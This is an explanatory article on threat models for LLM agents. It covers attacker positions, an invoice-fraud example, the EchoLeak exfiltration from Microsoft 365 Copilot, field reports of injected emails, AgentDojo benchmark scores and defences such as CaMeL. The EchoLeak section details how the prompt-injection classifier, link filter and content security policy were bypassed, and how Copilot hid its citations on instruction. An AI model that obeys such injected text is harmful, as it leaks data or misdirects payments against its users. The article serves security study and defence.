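# Threat models for LLM agents: attackers who control inputs, the system prompt or the API provider

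## What an LLM agent is and who can interfere with it

An LLM agent is a program that carries out tasks using a large language model (LLM), a system that takes in text and produces text. Unlike a chatbot, which only replies with text, an agent also takes actions such as searching the web, editing files, sending email or moving money, often in many small steps that no person approves individually. The model usually runs on the servers of a company such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, and the rest of the agent reaches it over the internet.

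An LLM agent's actions depend on text that many parties write or handle. Strangers write the emails and web pages it reads. A software company writes its standing instructions, other firms supply its tools, and one or more companies carry its requests to the model and return the replies. Any of them could try to turn the agent against its user. Security researchers therefore begin with a threat model, which states what an attacker controls, knows and wants, and which parties are trusted. An agent that withstands a stranger's emails may still be vulnerable to the company that runs its model, so a claim that an agent is secure means little unless it specifies the attacker.

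### The loop

The part of the agent on the user's side is the client, the software that sends requests to the model and carries out what comes back. Each request opens with the system prompt, *s*, the standing instructions that the agent's developer places before everything else. Then comes the user's request, *u*. The model, *M*, returns an output, *y*. Sometimes *y* is an answer for the user to read. Often it is a tool call, a structured piece of text that names an action and its details, for example a payment with an amount and an account number. The client performs the action and receives a tool result, *o*, such as the text of a web page or a bank's confirmation. It adds *y* and *o* to the conversation and sends the whole thing to the model again. At every turn, then,

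*y* = *M*(*s*, *u*, earlier steps)

where the earlier steps are all previous outputs and tool results, in order. The loop ends when *y* contains no tool call. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers, puts the division of labour bluntly: the model "never runs anything on its own". AWS's *tool use* documents the same arrangement for the models that Amazon hosts.

A permission check, *G*, can sit between the tool call and the action. It is code on the client that allows or blocks each tool call by fixed rules, regardless of the model's output. The loop does not include *G*, so someone has to write it. Without it, the agent carries out every tool call.

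Some tool calls never pass through the client. Anthropic runs web search, page fetching, code execution and tool search on its own servers, and these calls usually finish before the response reaches the client, so *G* cannot block them. Amazon also offers a server-side mode. Anthropic says the vast majority of tool traffic goes to tools that developers define and run themselves, so a check on the client covers most actions, but a careful developer has to find out which ones it misses.

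The model receives all of this as one run of text. *Silent Egress* (2026) describes how an agent merges trusted instructions and outside content, such as search results, into a single "flat context window". Providers do label the pieces. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's account of how its models should behave, ranks OpenAI's own rules above the developer's instructions and the developer's above the user's. Tool outputs have no authority unless a higher-ranking instruction gives them some. But OpenAI has to train the model to follow this ranking, and it concedes that its production models do not yet fully reflect the document, so an instruction in an email can still sway *y*. In *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, Chu (2026) uses the term "principal trust inversion" for cases where the least trusted source of text ends up steering the agent.

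### One invoice, step by step

For example, a furniture workshop might use an agent to read its office inbox and pay suppliers. In the system prompt, the developer, a small software company, tells the model to pay only suppliers in the workshop's records and to ask the bookkeeper when something looks odd. The agent has tools to read the inbox, look up a supplier, make a payment and send an email. Its permission check allows any reading, but allows a payment only if it is under €5,000 and the account appears in the supplier records.

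On Friday the bookkeeper types a request, *u*, to pay the invoices that came in this week. The first output, *y*₁, is a call to the inbox tool. *G* allows it, and the tool result *o*₁ contains an email from a timber merchant with an invoice for €1,840 and an account number. The client sends *s*, *u*, *y*₁ and *o*₁ to the model. The next output, *y*₂, is a call to look up the merchant, and *o*₂ contains the account on file. The third output, *y*₃, is the payment call. It satisfies both of *G*'s rules, so the client instructs the bank, and *o*₃ is the bank's confirmation. The last output, *y*₄, is a short report to the bookkeeper, and the loop ends.

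That one payment took four requests to the model. All four included the system prompt, and three included the merchant's email. Anyone who can read the traffic between the client and the model sees the workshop's suppliers, prices and account numbers.

Now suppose that the email comes from a fraudster and says that the merchant has changed banks. If the model acts on it, *y*₃ names the fraudster's account. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) studies similar agents, which hold a payment key or a mailbox, and an attacker who "controls content, not code" and wants, among other things, to redirect a payout. The paper assumes that the attack on the model succeeds and examines what the surrounding software does with the bad tool call. Whether the workshop loses its money then depends on the rules in *G*. A rule that only checks whether the agent may use the payment tool lets the payment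 through, while one that compares the account with the supplier records stops it, unless the fraudster has tampered with those records too.

### Who can read or set what

An attacker position is the part of the agent system that the attacker can read or change. We can describe positions fairly exactly using the symbols of the loop.

| Party | Can read | Can set |
|---|---|---|
| Author of an email or web page | Nothing inside the agent, only effects that reach the outside world | Part of some *o* |
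| User | *u* and the answers | *u* |
| Developer | *s*, and whatever the client reports back | *s*, and usually the client with its *G* |
| Tool maker | The details in each call to its tool | The tool's description, which is part of *s*, and the tool's *o* |
| Router | *s*, *u*, every *o* and every *y* | Any of these in transit, above all *y* |
| API provider | *s*, *u*, every *o* and every *y* | *M*, and so every *y*; additions to *s* |

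The author of an email can attack an agent through indirect prompt injection, in which someone other than the user hides instructions in content that the agent reads. NIST, the US standards agency, uses the term "agent hijacking" when such instructions make an agent take harmful actions. The fraudster needs only an email address. The workshop cannot block this route because it has to read mail from its suppliers, and the honest timber merchant reaches the agent in the same way. The attacker's influence can also outlast the session. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) divides the model's context into the system prompt, stored memory and tool outputs, and assumes the attacker has some influence over the last two. In the workshop, a false note about the merchant's bank could stay in the agent's memory for months.

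The developer sets *s*, so a dishonest employee there could change it. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of the attack surface of agents, lists insiders as a class of adversary who might plant instructions in the system prompt or switch off logging. The developer usually writes the client too, so a dishonest developer can also weaken *G*. OpenAI may insert additional system messages, which the developer never sees, ahead of *u*.

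Tool makers write some of it too. A model learns what a tool does from a description, which OpenAI's scheme places in a system or developer message. The firm behind the workshop's inbox connector can therefore try to influence the model through the emails its tool returns, which should carry no authority, or through the tool's description, which has the authority of the message it sits in. *Taming OpenClaw* (2026), a security analysis of autonomous agents, includes a supply-chain attacker whose plugin may run arbitrary code or intercept API calls within the environment where plugins run. If that environment isn't isolated from the rest of the workshop's client, a connector like that may be able to rewrite *G* without having to influence the model.

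Some agents use a router, a service that relays requests between the client and one or more providers and sees them in plain text. The router's operator can replace a good *y*₃ from the model with a bad one, whereas the fraudster who wrote the email has to get the model to produce a bad *y*₃ and may fail.

The API provider, the company that runs the model and returns its outputs over the network, controls *M*. It can change the model, swap it for another or return any output it likes, and the client can't tell whether a false *y* came from the provider or the router. Most research on prompt injection sets this possibility aside. *What Guides the Agent?* (2026) does so explicitly. It writes the agent as *y* = *F*(*q*, *C*), with a user query *q* and an outside context *C*, and assumes the agent is "honest but vulnerable", meaning that outsiders may mislead it but it never intends harm. That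 assumption is reasonable for a study of attacks through emails and web pages, but it does not hold if the provider is hostile.

The email author, the router and the provider do not set *G*, as long as it runs on the client and the client is sound. The same two rules apply to the payment call *y*₃, whoever caused it.

### When the user is the attacker

Much of the older work on language-model security treats the user as the attacker. *Commercial LLM Agents Are Already Vulnerable to Simple Yet Dangerous Attacks* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes malicious users, who talk to the model directly to get something harmful out of it, from external attackers, who tamper with the web pages, data and services an agent relies on. A malicious user attacks the developer, for instance by extracting a secret system prompt, or third parties, by sending them spam. On a system that several customers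 share, the victims may be the other customers. *Taming OpenClaw* describes a "malicious tenant" who tries to break out of an assigned compartment and read other customers' stored data.

In the workshop this would be an employee who tells the agent to pay a private account. The instruction arrives in *u*, as legitimate orders do, so a defence that looks for instructions from outsiders won't detect it. A defence built to protect users has to assume that *u* is trustworthy, and most of the prompt-injection literature makes this assumption.

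### The parts of a threat model

Chu describes an attacker by position, knowledge, goal and persistence. NIST's similar taxonomy, in *Adversarial Machine Learning* by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and access, and knowledge, according to the OECD's summary. Persistence is worth listing separately for agents because they keep memories.

Chu's attacker positions are coarser than those in the table above. Chu divides attackers into outsiders who can plant content, users with limited rights, and people in the supply chain who can compromise models, tools or frameworks. The last group includes both a dishonest provider, who controls every output, and the author of a bad plugin, who may control only a single tool.

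Attackers differ in how much they know about an agent. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) follows Kerckhoffs's principle, the rule in cryptography that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows its design, so it assumes the attacker knows the prompt templates and tool formats. A white-box attacker also has the model's weights and can compute which changes to a text move the output toward what they want, while a black-box attacker can only send queries and read replies. The paper also separates an attacker who knows the exact task and details such as file names from one who must write a text that works whatever the user asks. Knowledge of the task can be easy to get. In the invoice example, anyone who sends a firm an invoice can guess that somebody will ask for it to be paid. An attacker doesn't always need to know the agent's internals.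 Li and colleagues planted posts on Reddit that sent a commercial web agent to a fake shop, where it gave up card details in 10 out of 10 trials, though the researchers couldn't see how it worked inside. The trials tested the agents of early 2025, so the rate is a historical figure.

Attackers' goals are usually grouped into confidentiality (reading what should stay secret), integrity (altering what the agent does) and availability (stopping it from working). Dehghantanha has a finer list of seven that includes fraud and running up the victim's bills. For agents, the most useful distinction is between attacks on secrecy and attacks on actions, because an attacker's position can be strong for one and weak for the other. Suppose the fraudster wants the workshop's supplier list rather than its money. The agent must make an outgoing tool call, such as an email to the fraudster, and *G* has a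 chance to block it. The router and the provider already hold the list, because the client sent it to them as part of an ordinary request, so they need no tool call and leave no trace on the client. To redirect the €1,840, however, all three need a *y* that gets past *G* in the workshop's set-up.

Persistence concerns the time between planting an attack and its effect. Chu distinguishes attacks that work within a single call to the model, within one session, across sessions through stored memory, and from below the level of sessions. The last class includes backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a model shows only when a chosen signal, the trigger, is present. A backdoored model might handle the workshop's invoices correctly for a year, then misdirect one when a particular phrase appears. Chu's review of 116 papers, which runs to April 2026, found no benchmark for attacks across sessions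 or from below them. Chu classified the papers alone, so the survey's finer counts are uncertain, but its finding of no benchmarks for these two classes is unlikely to be far off.

Chu's last class also includes slow drift in an agent's behaviour that nobody planted, which stretches the idea of an attack. A US government request for information on agent security in the Federal Register (2026) makes a more useful distinction. It lists adversarial data and deliberately planted backdoors separately from uncompromised models that still behave dangerously, where there is no attacker whose position could be described.

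*Trident* (2026), which proposes a defence for agents, has a fairly complete threat model. The attacker can place any text in emails, web pages and files, but cannot touch the model's weights, the system prompts, the tools, the policies or the component that enforces them. The attacker knows how the defence works and can adapt to it. They cannot see what the models are reading, but they can see outside effects, such as an email arriving at their own address. An attack succeeds if the agent makes tool calls beyond the permissions the user intended, or is tricked into granting itself new permissions. *Trident* treats the user as trusted, along with any source that the policy declares trustworthy because no attacker can write to it. Its example of such a source is the user's own calendar, but that assumption may not hold in practice, since many calendars accept invitations from strangers.

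### Three threat models for custom GPTs

Threat models can also start from who is malicious. In November 2023 OpenAI began letting people make custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT with their own instructions, uploaded files, web access and links to outside services. *Opening A Pandora's Box* (Tao, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) considers two parties, the GPT (standing for its developer) and the user, each either benign or malicious. Three of the four combinations contain an attacker.

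In the researchers' example of a malicious GPT and a benign user, the user asks for help with the grammar of a tax form. The GPT corrects the grammar, but it also changes a digit in the user's social security number and sends the private data to an outside address. The developer has used *s* from the loop and a tool to attack both secrecy and the agent's actions. When the GPT is benign and the user is malicious, the user might extract the developer's confidential instructions or tamper with files that the GPT's other users share. When both are malicious, they use the platform to distribute malware and other harmful material, and the victims are third parties.

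Tao and colleagues searched for concrete attacks using STRIDE, a checklist that sorts threats into spoofing, tampering, repudiation (denying that one did something), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. They report 26 attack routes, 19 of which they validated fully or partly on the real platform. They considered the other seven feasible in theory but did not carry them out, to avoid affecting a live system. So 19 out of 26 is not a success rate, and it doesn't measure how often anyone uses these routes. The total also depends on how one counts. The summary table names 15 kinds of attack, several of them under more than one threat model. Counting each once per model gives 25: 12 for the malicious GPT, 10 for the malicious user and 3 for the case where both are malicious.

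The published version, *A Systematic Threat Modeling of LLM Applications* (Tao, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), has the same two figures. They describe the platform in its first weeks, before OpenAI opened its GPT store, so they are weak evidence about what would work on it now. The classification is less dated, but the only attackers it covers are a GPT's developer and its users. It doesn't treat OpenAI, which runs the model, as an attacker, and it doesn't include a router. It does include outside web pages, but only those set up by the developer or by a user who has extracted the GPT's instructions and then builds sites to target its other users. It therefore leaves out the fraudster who writes to the furniture workshop, who is neither a developer nor a user.

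## An attacker who only sends an email

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs, part of the security company Aim Security, showed that one email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak a company's confidential data. Copilot, an assistant built into Microsoft's office software, answers employees' questions by searching their mail, documents and chats. Aim Labs named the flaw EchoLeak, and it is listed in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities as CVE-2025-32711.

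*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes an attacker who wants an organisation's internal files or messages and controls the text of an email to an employee. The attacker has no accomplice inside and cannot query Copilot, which only the organisation's staff can open. The employee has Copilot switched on, with access to whatever the employee can read, and uses it at least occasionally for ordinary work. The paper also assumes that the spam filter delivers the email, which is plausible for a text-only message with no malware.

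### How the email reached the model

Copilot uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches for passages relevant to a question and puts them into the model's context. In the loop's notation, the employee's question *u* triggers a search, which returns the passages as a tool result, *o*. The attacker writes part of *o* only if the search retrieves their email.

Many systems of this kind convert every passage and every question into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts on similar subjects get vectors that point in similar directions. The software then retrieves the passages whose vectors **p** have the highest cosine similarity to the question's vector **q**:

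cos(**p**, **q**) = **p** · **q** / (|**p**| |**q**|)

The value is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and falls as they diverge. An email about one subject has one vector, so the search retrieves it only for questions close to that subject. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025), the report from Aim Labs, describes a long email written to get around this limit. The software would split the email into many passages, each with the same instructions but on a different office topic, such as onboarding or leave. An email with *n* passages has *n* chances of lying close to the question. Ravia did not know whether Copilot's search used vectors, because Microsoft does not publish the details. Copilot retrieved the email for questions on various topics, but the report does not give a rate.

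The attack required the employee to ask Copilot a question. Aim Labs calls it "zero-click" because the employee did not have to open the email, follow a link or approve anything.

### The safeguards that failed

Microsoft had put a classifier in front of the model to catch prompt injections. The researchers got past it by addressing the instructions to the human recipient and never mentioning an AI. Office emails often ask people to compile or send information, so a classifier that blocked every such request would block many legitimate emails.

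The attacker also needed to get data out, so the email included instructions for the model to take the most sensitive item in its context and put it in a web address on the attacker's server. Servers log the addresses that browsers request, so a single visit would deliver the item. Copilot filtered outside links from its answers, but only those written in the usual form of Markdown, the notation it uses to format answers. The filter missed links written in a second Markdown form.

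A link works only if someone clicks on it, whereas the browser loads an image as soon as the answer appears. The gap in the filter let images through as well, but the browser's content security policy, a list of the sites from which the page may load images, blocked the request because the attacker's server was not on the list. Several Microsoft services were on it, so the researchers looked for one that would fetch an outside address on request. They first found one in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing service, but it worked only if the victim had accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. They then found one in Teams, Microsoft's chat service, that didn't require this. The browser contacted Teams, which then contacted the attacker's server using an address that contained the stolen item.

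Copilot normally cites the documents it used for an answer, which might have alerted the employee. But the attacker's email included an instruction to its recipient not to mention the email, supposedly for compliance reasons, and Copilot followed it. According to Reddy and Gujral, the employee would have seen something that looked like a broken link or image.

The model put the secret in *y*, an ordinary answer, and the client sent it out by displaying that answer, without the model sending anything through a tool. A permission check like the workshop's *G*, which inspects only tool calls, would have missed this. Copilot's closest equivalent to *G* was the content security policy, which applied a fixed rule whatever the model wrote. It failed because its allowlist included a service that would fetch pages for anyone.

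Willison (2025) recognised a pattern already seen in a dozen products. The danger arises whenever one system combines access to private data, exposure to hostile text and a way to send data out. Copilot had all three. Its designers could hardly remove the first two from an assistant that reads a company's mail, so the remaining option was to remove its ability to send data out.

### Severity, repair and victims

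Aim Labs reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install. Both companies made the flaw public on 11 June.

The entry in GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database, gives the flaw two severity scores on the same ten-point scale, 9.3 (critical) from Microsoft and 7.5 (high) from NIST. Both judged that an attacker could easily exploit it over the network, without privileges or any action by the user, and that the loss of confidentiality was high. Microsoft's score is higher because it assumed that the harm spread beyond the vulnerable component and that the attacker could also alter some data, neither of which NIST assumed.

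Microsoft has confirmed that the flaw affected no customers, according to Aim Labs' Q&A page, *EchoLeak*. The US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded exploitation as "none" three days after publication. No known evidence contradicts this, but outsiders cannot easily check it because Microsoft runs the service and a victim would have noticed little. The phrase "real-world" in the full title of Reddy and Gujral's paper is true only in the sense that EchoLeak was demonstrated on a widely used product.

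Aim Labs contradicts itself on whether a customer could have prevented the attack. Ravia's report says that, to the researchers' knowledge, no administrator setting would have helped, while the Q&A page says that organisations could configure Copilot to ignore external email. If the Q&A page is right, administrators could have prevented the attack, but Copilot would then have been unable to read email from customers or suppliers.

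### An old idea in the cheapest position

Reddy and Gujral credit Greshake and colleagues with demonstrating indirect prompt injection in 2023 by using hidden text on a web page to make a chatbot override its system rules. The attacker was outside the conversation and needed no access to the chatbot.

An email attack on Copilot followed within a year. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a flaw that a researcher found in February 2024 and Microsoft fixed that July. A phishing email made Copilot search the inbox and hide what it found in a link, using characters that the user could not see. The user still had to click the link, which the later EchoLeak attack did not require.

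An attacker who only sends an email needs less than any other attacker. A developer has to win the customer's business, a tool maker has to persuade someone to install the tool, and a router or API provider needs the client to send it traffic. All of them have some sort of agreement with the victim, who can usually give the police a name. The email's sender needs only an address to write to, with no account on the victim's system, no insider and no contract, and can send the same message to thousands of companies. More than 10,000 businesses had adopted Copilot by mid-2024, according to Reddy and Gujral, and CISA's assessment lists the attack as automatable.

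The hard part is finding an email that works, which takes skill and time. Aim Labs had to get past several safeguards in turn, and a criminal would probably want a copy of Copilot to practise on. The attacker only has to do this work once for all victims. But because Copilot is a hosted service, Microsoft ended the attack for every customer with one repair on its servers.

A stranger who can only make a payment can also get instructions to an agent. In *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, Vissers and Van hamme (2026) describe a test on a digital bank with more than 20 million customers. They sent €0.02 to a customer's account and put instructions in the transfer's description field. When the customer asked the assistant to show recent transactions, it read the description and could deliver a convincing phishing message inside the bank's own app.

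### Attacks outside the laboratory

The bunq attack was also a demonstration, found by a security firm that was helping the bank. So was ShadowLeak, a 2025 attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research feature when connected to a user's Gmail. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) explains that a crafted email could make the agent search the inbox and send data to the attacker's site. The request came from the service's own servers, so the user's browser and the employer's monitoring might show no trace of it. The paper says this was not evidence of a campaign with victims. Constantin (2026) reported in *AI agent security* that four research teams broke AI agents within ten days in July 2026. The targets included Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser agent. These cases show that new products keep having the weakness, but they give little indication of how often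 criminals use it.

Criminals and others are already planting instructions where they hope agents will read them. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) found validated injections on thousands of web pages and hosts, most of them generated from a fairly small set of templates. Google's researchers also found injections on live websites, using a crawl that collects 2–3 billion pages a month, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. The presence of an injection doesn't show that any agent obeyed it.

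Much of the early evidence on email attacks concerned security filters rather than agents. Scholten and Filar (2026), in *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection*, wrote in June that almost all the injections their company, Sublime Security, was seeing in the wild were meant to make AI security tools pass a malicious email as harmless. In a similar trick, attackers also pad phishing emails with tiny, innocent text about sportswear or a love story. One researcher who had counted a few dozen cases in a week told IT Brew, "We did not see it work". In both cases the attacker wants to get past a filter and reach a human reader, so no agent has to act.

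Counting such attacks by their outward signs can badly overcount them. Microsoft (2026) searched for emails containing a type of invisible character that researchers had used to hide instructions from people but not from models. The search matched about 21,000 messages on 8 February 2026 and more than 1.3 million the next day. Microsoft's researchers examined a sample and found no instructions to an AI. The senders were ordinary phishers who had split words such as "funding" with invisible characters to get them past keyword filters.

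In October 2026, two security companies described emails aimed at assistants that read the inbox. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* that one of them, Barracuda, had analysed a phishing campaign whose emails contained a password-protected attachment for the recipient and hidden instructions for the assistant. If the recipient overlooked the email, the assistant might present it as urgent in its summary. Barracuda also described an invoice email with hidden instructions telling the assistant to list a change to a supplier's payment details as a priority. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was.

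*Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes a campaign similar to the workshop's case. On 22 October, Sublime Security observed emails with fake invoices for around $88,000, sent mostly to financial controllers. Hidden text instructed any agent reading the mailbox to forward the message and its PDF to what appeared to be the target's own accounts department. A rule against emailing strangers wouldn't prevent this, because the recipient is a colleague, who would then receive a false invoice from someone they trust. Sublime tested the email on several models. Some never surfaced the hidden text, some included it in their summaries, and others recognised the injection and advised reporting it. Trent doesn't mention any agent forwarding the invoice.

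Neither October report names a victim. Darktrace's *Comment les attaques par injection de prompt transmises par email peuvent cibler* (2026) put the number of confirmed victims of prompt injection at a handful as of May. That figure covers every route of attack, so it doesn't show how many victims were attacked by email. Confirmed losses are rare compared with attempts, but that may partly be because successful attacks are hard to recognize. A successful EchoLeak attack would have looked like a broken image, and an invoice forwarded by an agent would probably be recorded as ordinary invoice fraud.

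### What the email could not do

The EchoLeak attacker could not change the system prompt, so the email had to influence the model despite Microsoft's instructions. The attacker also needed the employee to ask a question and the search to retrieve the right passage, and could control neither.

The attacker also could not see the model's outputs directly. They saw only the address that reached their server, including whatever item the model had selected as most sensitive. If nothing arrived, they could not tell whether the classifier had blocked the email, the search had not retrieved it or the model had ignored it.

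An attacker who only sends an email cannot change a tool call after the model has written it, so if the workshop's model ignores the fraudster's email, the timber merchant gets the money.

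## An attacker who controls tool results in the AgentDojo tests

Whether the timber merchant gets the money depends on how often the model ignores emails like the fraudster's, and incidents such as EchoLeak don't show how often that happens. To measure it, researchers need an agent they can attack hundreds of times without harming anyone. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) provides a set of simulated workplaces for this purpose, and researchers were still using it in 2026 to compare defences against indirect prompt injection.

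Each workplace has its own tools and invented data, such as an inbox or a bank account. The agent receives a user task, such as paying the bill in a certain file. The attacker has a goal, such as making the agent send as much money as possible to the attacker's account. AgentDojo pairs every user task in a workplace with every attacker goal there, and each pair is one attack case.

| Workplace | Tools | User tasks | Attacker goals | Attack cases |
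|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office (email, calendar, files) | 24 | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack (team chat, web pages) | 11 | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel agency | 28 | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 11 | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 74 | 97 | 27 | 629 |

Some studies from 2026 use a larger version, which has 949 pairs by the count in *Bounded Agents* (2026).

### What the attacker may write and know

The AgentDojo attacker can write only part of some tool result (*o* in the loop). The benchmark marks places where an outsider's text would naturally appear, such as the body of an email or the contents of a web page, and inserts the attack text there.

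The AgentDojo attacker is in the same position as the workshop's fraudster, but has an advantage over the EchoLeak attacker, who had to hope that Copilot's search would retrieve the email. Debenedetti and colleagues put the attack text where the agent will read it while doing the task, so AgentDojo's attack success rate is the chance that an attack works once it has reached the model.

An attacker may also use facts about the target, such as the names of the user and the model. An attacker who leaves the names out loses very little, but getting one wrong greatly weakens the attack. Against GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's best models, a text that named nobody succeeded in 45.8% of cases. The rate was 47.7% with both names correct and about 23% with one wrong.

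AgentDojo reports three scores. Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when there is no attack. Utility under attack is the share of attack cases in which the agent completes the user's task without side effects from the attack. The attack success rate is the share of attack cases in which the attacker reaches the goal. Ordinary code computes the scores by checking the state of the workplace, for instance whether a payment went to the attacker's account. Debenedetti and colleagues chose not to use a language model as the judge because text that fools the agent might fool the judge too.

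The scores have to be separate because an agent that refuses every request is useless but has an attack success rate of 0%. An attack can also succeed without spoiling the user's task, which leaves the user little reason to check for one. In *IterInject* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), an agent running DeepSeek-V4-Flash completed both the user's task and the attacker's in 28.8% of cases when attacked.

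### Success rates in 2024 and 2026

The scores from 2024 are now out of date. Every model completed less than 66% of the tasks, even without an attack. More capable models tended to be easier to attack, because weaker ones often failed at the attacker's task as well as the user's. Against GPT-4o, attacks in the Slack workplace succeeded 92% of the time, perhaps because the attacker wrote much of what the agent read there. In the travel workplace, no attack got the model to both book the most expensive hotel in Paris and email out the user's personal details, though it often did one of the two.

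Companies now publish their own figures in system cards, which describe a model's tests at release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports two main results on indirect injection. The model resisted 99.79% of attacks from OpenAI's own automated attacker, up from 96.23%. Gray Swan, a firm that tests AI systems by attacking them, also ran 1,810 attacks. The estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts at a scenario would succeed was 8.5%, compared with 27.0% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The model's failure rate is therefore 0.21% or 8.5%, depending on the attacks and how many tries the attacker gets.

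Digital Applied (2026) reports an attack success rate of 0.41% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, taken from the June system card. The test used coding tasks and an adaptive attacker with 200 attempts per scenario. The rate for Claude Opus 4.8 was 2.09%. Anthropic also reported that Mythos 5, Fable 5's sister model, had the best result yet on a Gray Swan benchmark for prompt injection. Agents that operate a web browser can do much worse. VentureBeat cites an Anthropic result in which 31.5% of attempts succeeded across 129 browser environments, before safeguards engaged. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 now have successors, whose system card Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed in November in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

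Google's model card for Gemini 3 gives no attack success rate, according to VentureBeat, and outside tests of Gemini disagree. In May 2026, Wizwand's leaderboard *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Total* listed success rates of 29.6% against Gemini 3.1 Pro, 27.2% against GPT-5.3-Codex and 10.7% against Claude Opus 4.6. In tests summarised in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, a preview version of Gemini 3.1 Pro never attempted the attacker's action, while the cheaper Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite attempted it 98% of the time.

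Nobody can rank the three companies from these numbers. VentureBeat makes this point about Anthropic's 31.5% and an OpenAI score of 0.963. The OpenAI score looks far better, but it measures resistance to known attacks on a single kind of task, whereas Anthropic's attacker changed its approach in response to what the model did.

### Training the model and filtering what it reads

One defence, which Google DeepMind (2025) calls "model hardening", is to train the model to ignore injected instructions. An automated attacker first writes injections that work in realistic scenarios, such as an email that asks for private information. The company then trains Gemini on those scenarios, using the response that follows the user's original request as the right answer. OpenAI also trains its models against an automated attacker, and uses the same kind of training to teach them to rank instructions by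 their source. A trained model needs no extra software and, according to Google DeepMind, performs about as well as before on normal tasks. But it may still obey an injection, because training makes this less likely without ruling out any action.

Another defence is a filter, usually a second, smaller model that reads each tool result before the main model does. It scores how closely the text resembles an injection, and if the score is above a threshold, the client withholds the text or stops the agent. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless emails. The filter that Debenedetti and colleagues tried in 2024 raised so many false alarms that the agent completed far fewer tasks.

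Newer filters differ widely in this respect. *CT0* (2026) tested several on 32 AgentDojo tasks, with 64 attack cases. Without a filter, 16 attacks succeeded and the agent completed 23 ordinary tasks. One filter cut the successful attacks to 4 but the completed tasks to 13. With another, 2 attacks succeeded and the agent completed 22 tasks. A fixed list of text patterns stopped every attack, but under attack the agent finished only 18 of 64 user tasks, compared with 42 without the list. The test used only two fixed attacks, and a list of patterns can easily block texts that its author has already seen.

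### Separating control from data

Training and filtering both rely on a model to recognise an attack. An alternative is to have the agent commit to a course of action before it reads anything an outsider wrote. AgentDojo includes a simple version called a tool filter, in which the model first picks the tools it will need and loses access to the rest. If the user asks for a summary of the inbox, the agent keeps the tool for reading email and loses the tool for sending it. The filter reduced the attack success rate against GPT-4o to 7.5%. It can't help when the user's task and the attack need the same tools, as they do in 17% of the cases. The workshop's agent has this problem because it uses the same tool for every payment.

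The tool filter can also prevent the agent from completing most of its tasks. *The Same Zero* (2026) ran it on the banking tasks with a DeepSeek model. No attack succeeded, but the agent completed only 25.0% of the user's tasks, compared with 86.6% without any defence. Attacks on the undefended agent succeeded in 4.3% of cases. That rate looks low partly because the four attack texts tested didn't include the one that Debenedetti and colleagues had found strongest.

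CaMeL, which a team including two of AgentDojo's creators proposed in 2025, separates control from data more thoroughly. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes how it works. A privileged model receives the user's request but none of the outside content, and writes a plan in a restricted form of Python. A quarantined model reads the emails and web pages. It has no tools and can only return values, such as the amount on an invoice. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, carries out the plan, makes the tool calls, and labels every value with its source and who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy allows or denies it based on the call, its details and their labels.

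In the workshop, the plan might be to fetch this week's emails, have the quarantined model extract the amount and account from each invoice, and pay. The fraudster's email can't add a step, because the model that wrote the plan never reads it, but it can supply a false account number. The interpreter labels that number as coming from an email, so a policy that accepts account numbers only from the supplier records will deny the payment. Without such a policy, the agent would follow the original plan and pay the fraudster.

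### What CaMeL costs

Planning in advance makes some tasks harder. The privileged model has to write code that extracts an account number from a tool result it hasn't seen, so it must know the format beforehand, whereas an ordinary agent can read the result first. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) found that AgentDojo's standard tool descriptions omit the format, and that CaMeL needed fuller ones to work reasonably well. Tasks in which the next step depends on what an email asks for are harder still, because a plan written beforehand can't include that step.

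Sources disagree about how much CaMeL reduces an agent's ability to complete tasks. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) says CaMeL performs comparably to an unprotected agent, but later tests by other groups were far less favourable. In *SecureClaw* (2026), none of the 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, but it completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, while SecureClaw's own system completed 59. *Kairos* (2026) also found that CaMeL completed fewer than half of the ordinary tasks. *ATrust* (2026), using Claude 3.5 Haiku, found that CaMeL blocked every attack but lowered utility under attack by 33.79 percentage points.

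All three of these papers propose a competing defence, and running someone else's system through an adapter can make it look worse than it is. For example, missing descriptions of tool formats would lower CaMeL's score, although a developer could write them once. But part of the loss comes from CaMeL's rules on where data may flow. In *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), CaMeL completed 18 of 48 tasks with its policies switched on, because these rules made many of the tasks impossible. Another system with similarly strict rules fell from 15 to 8 of the 21 tasks in the Slack workplace. Its creators observed that many tasks "involve flows that no secure policy would admit" and suggested asking the user to confirm those flows, but the agent would then have to stop and wait for a person, which people use agents to avoid.

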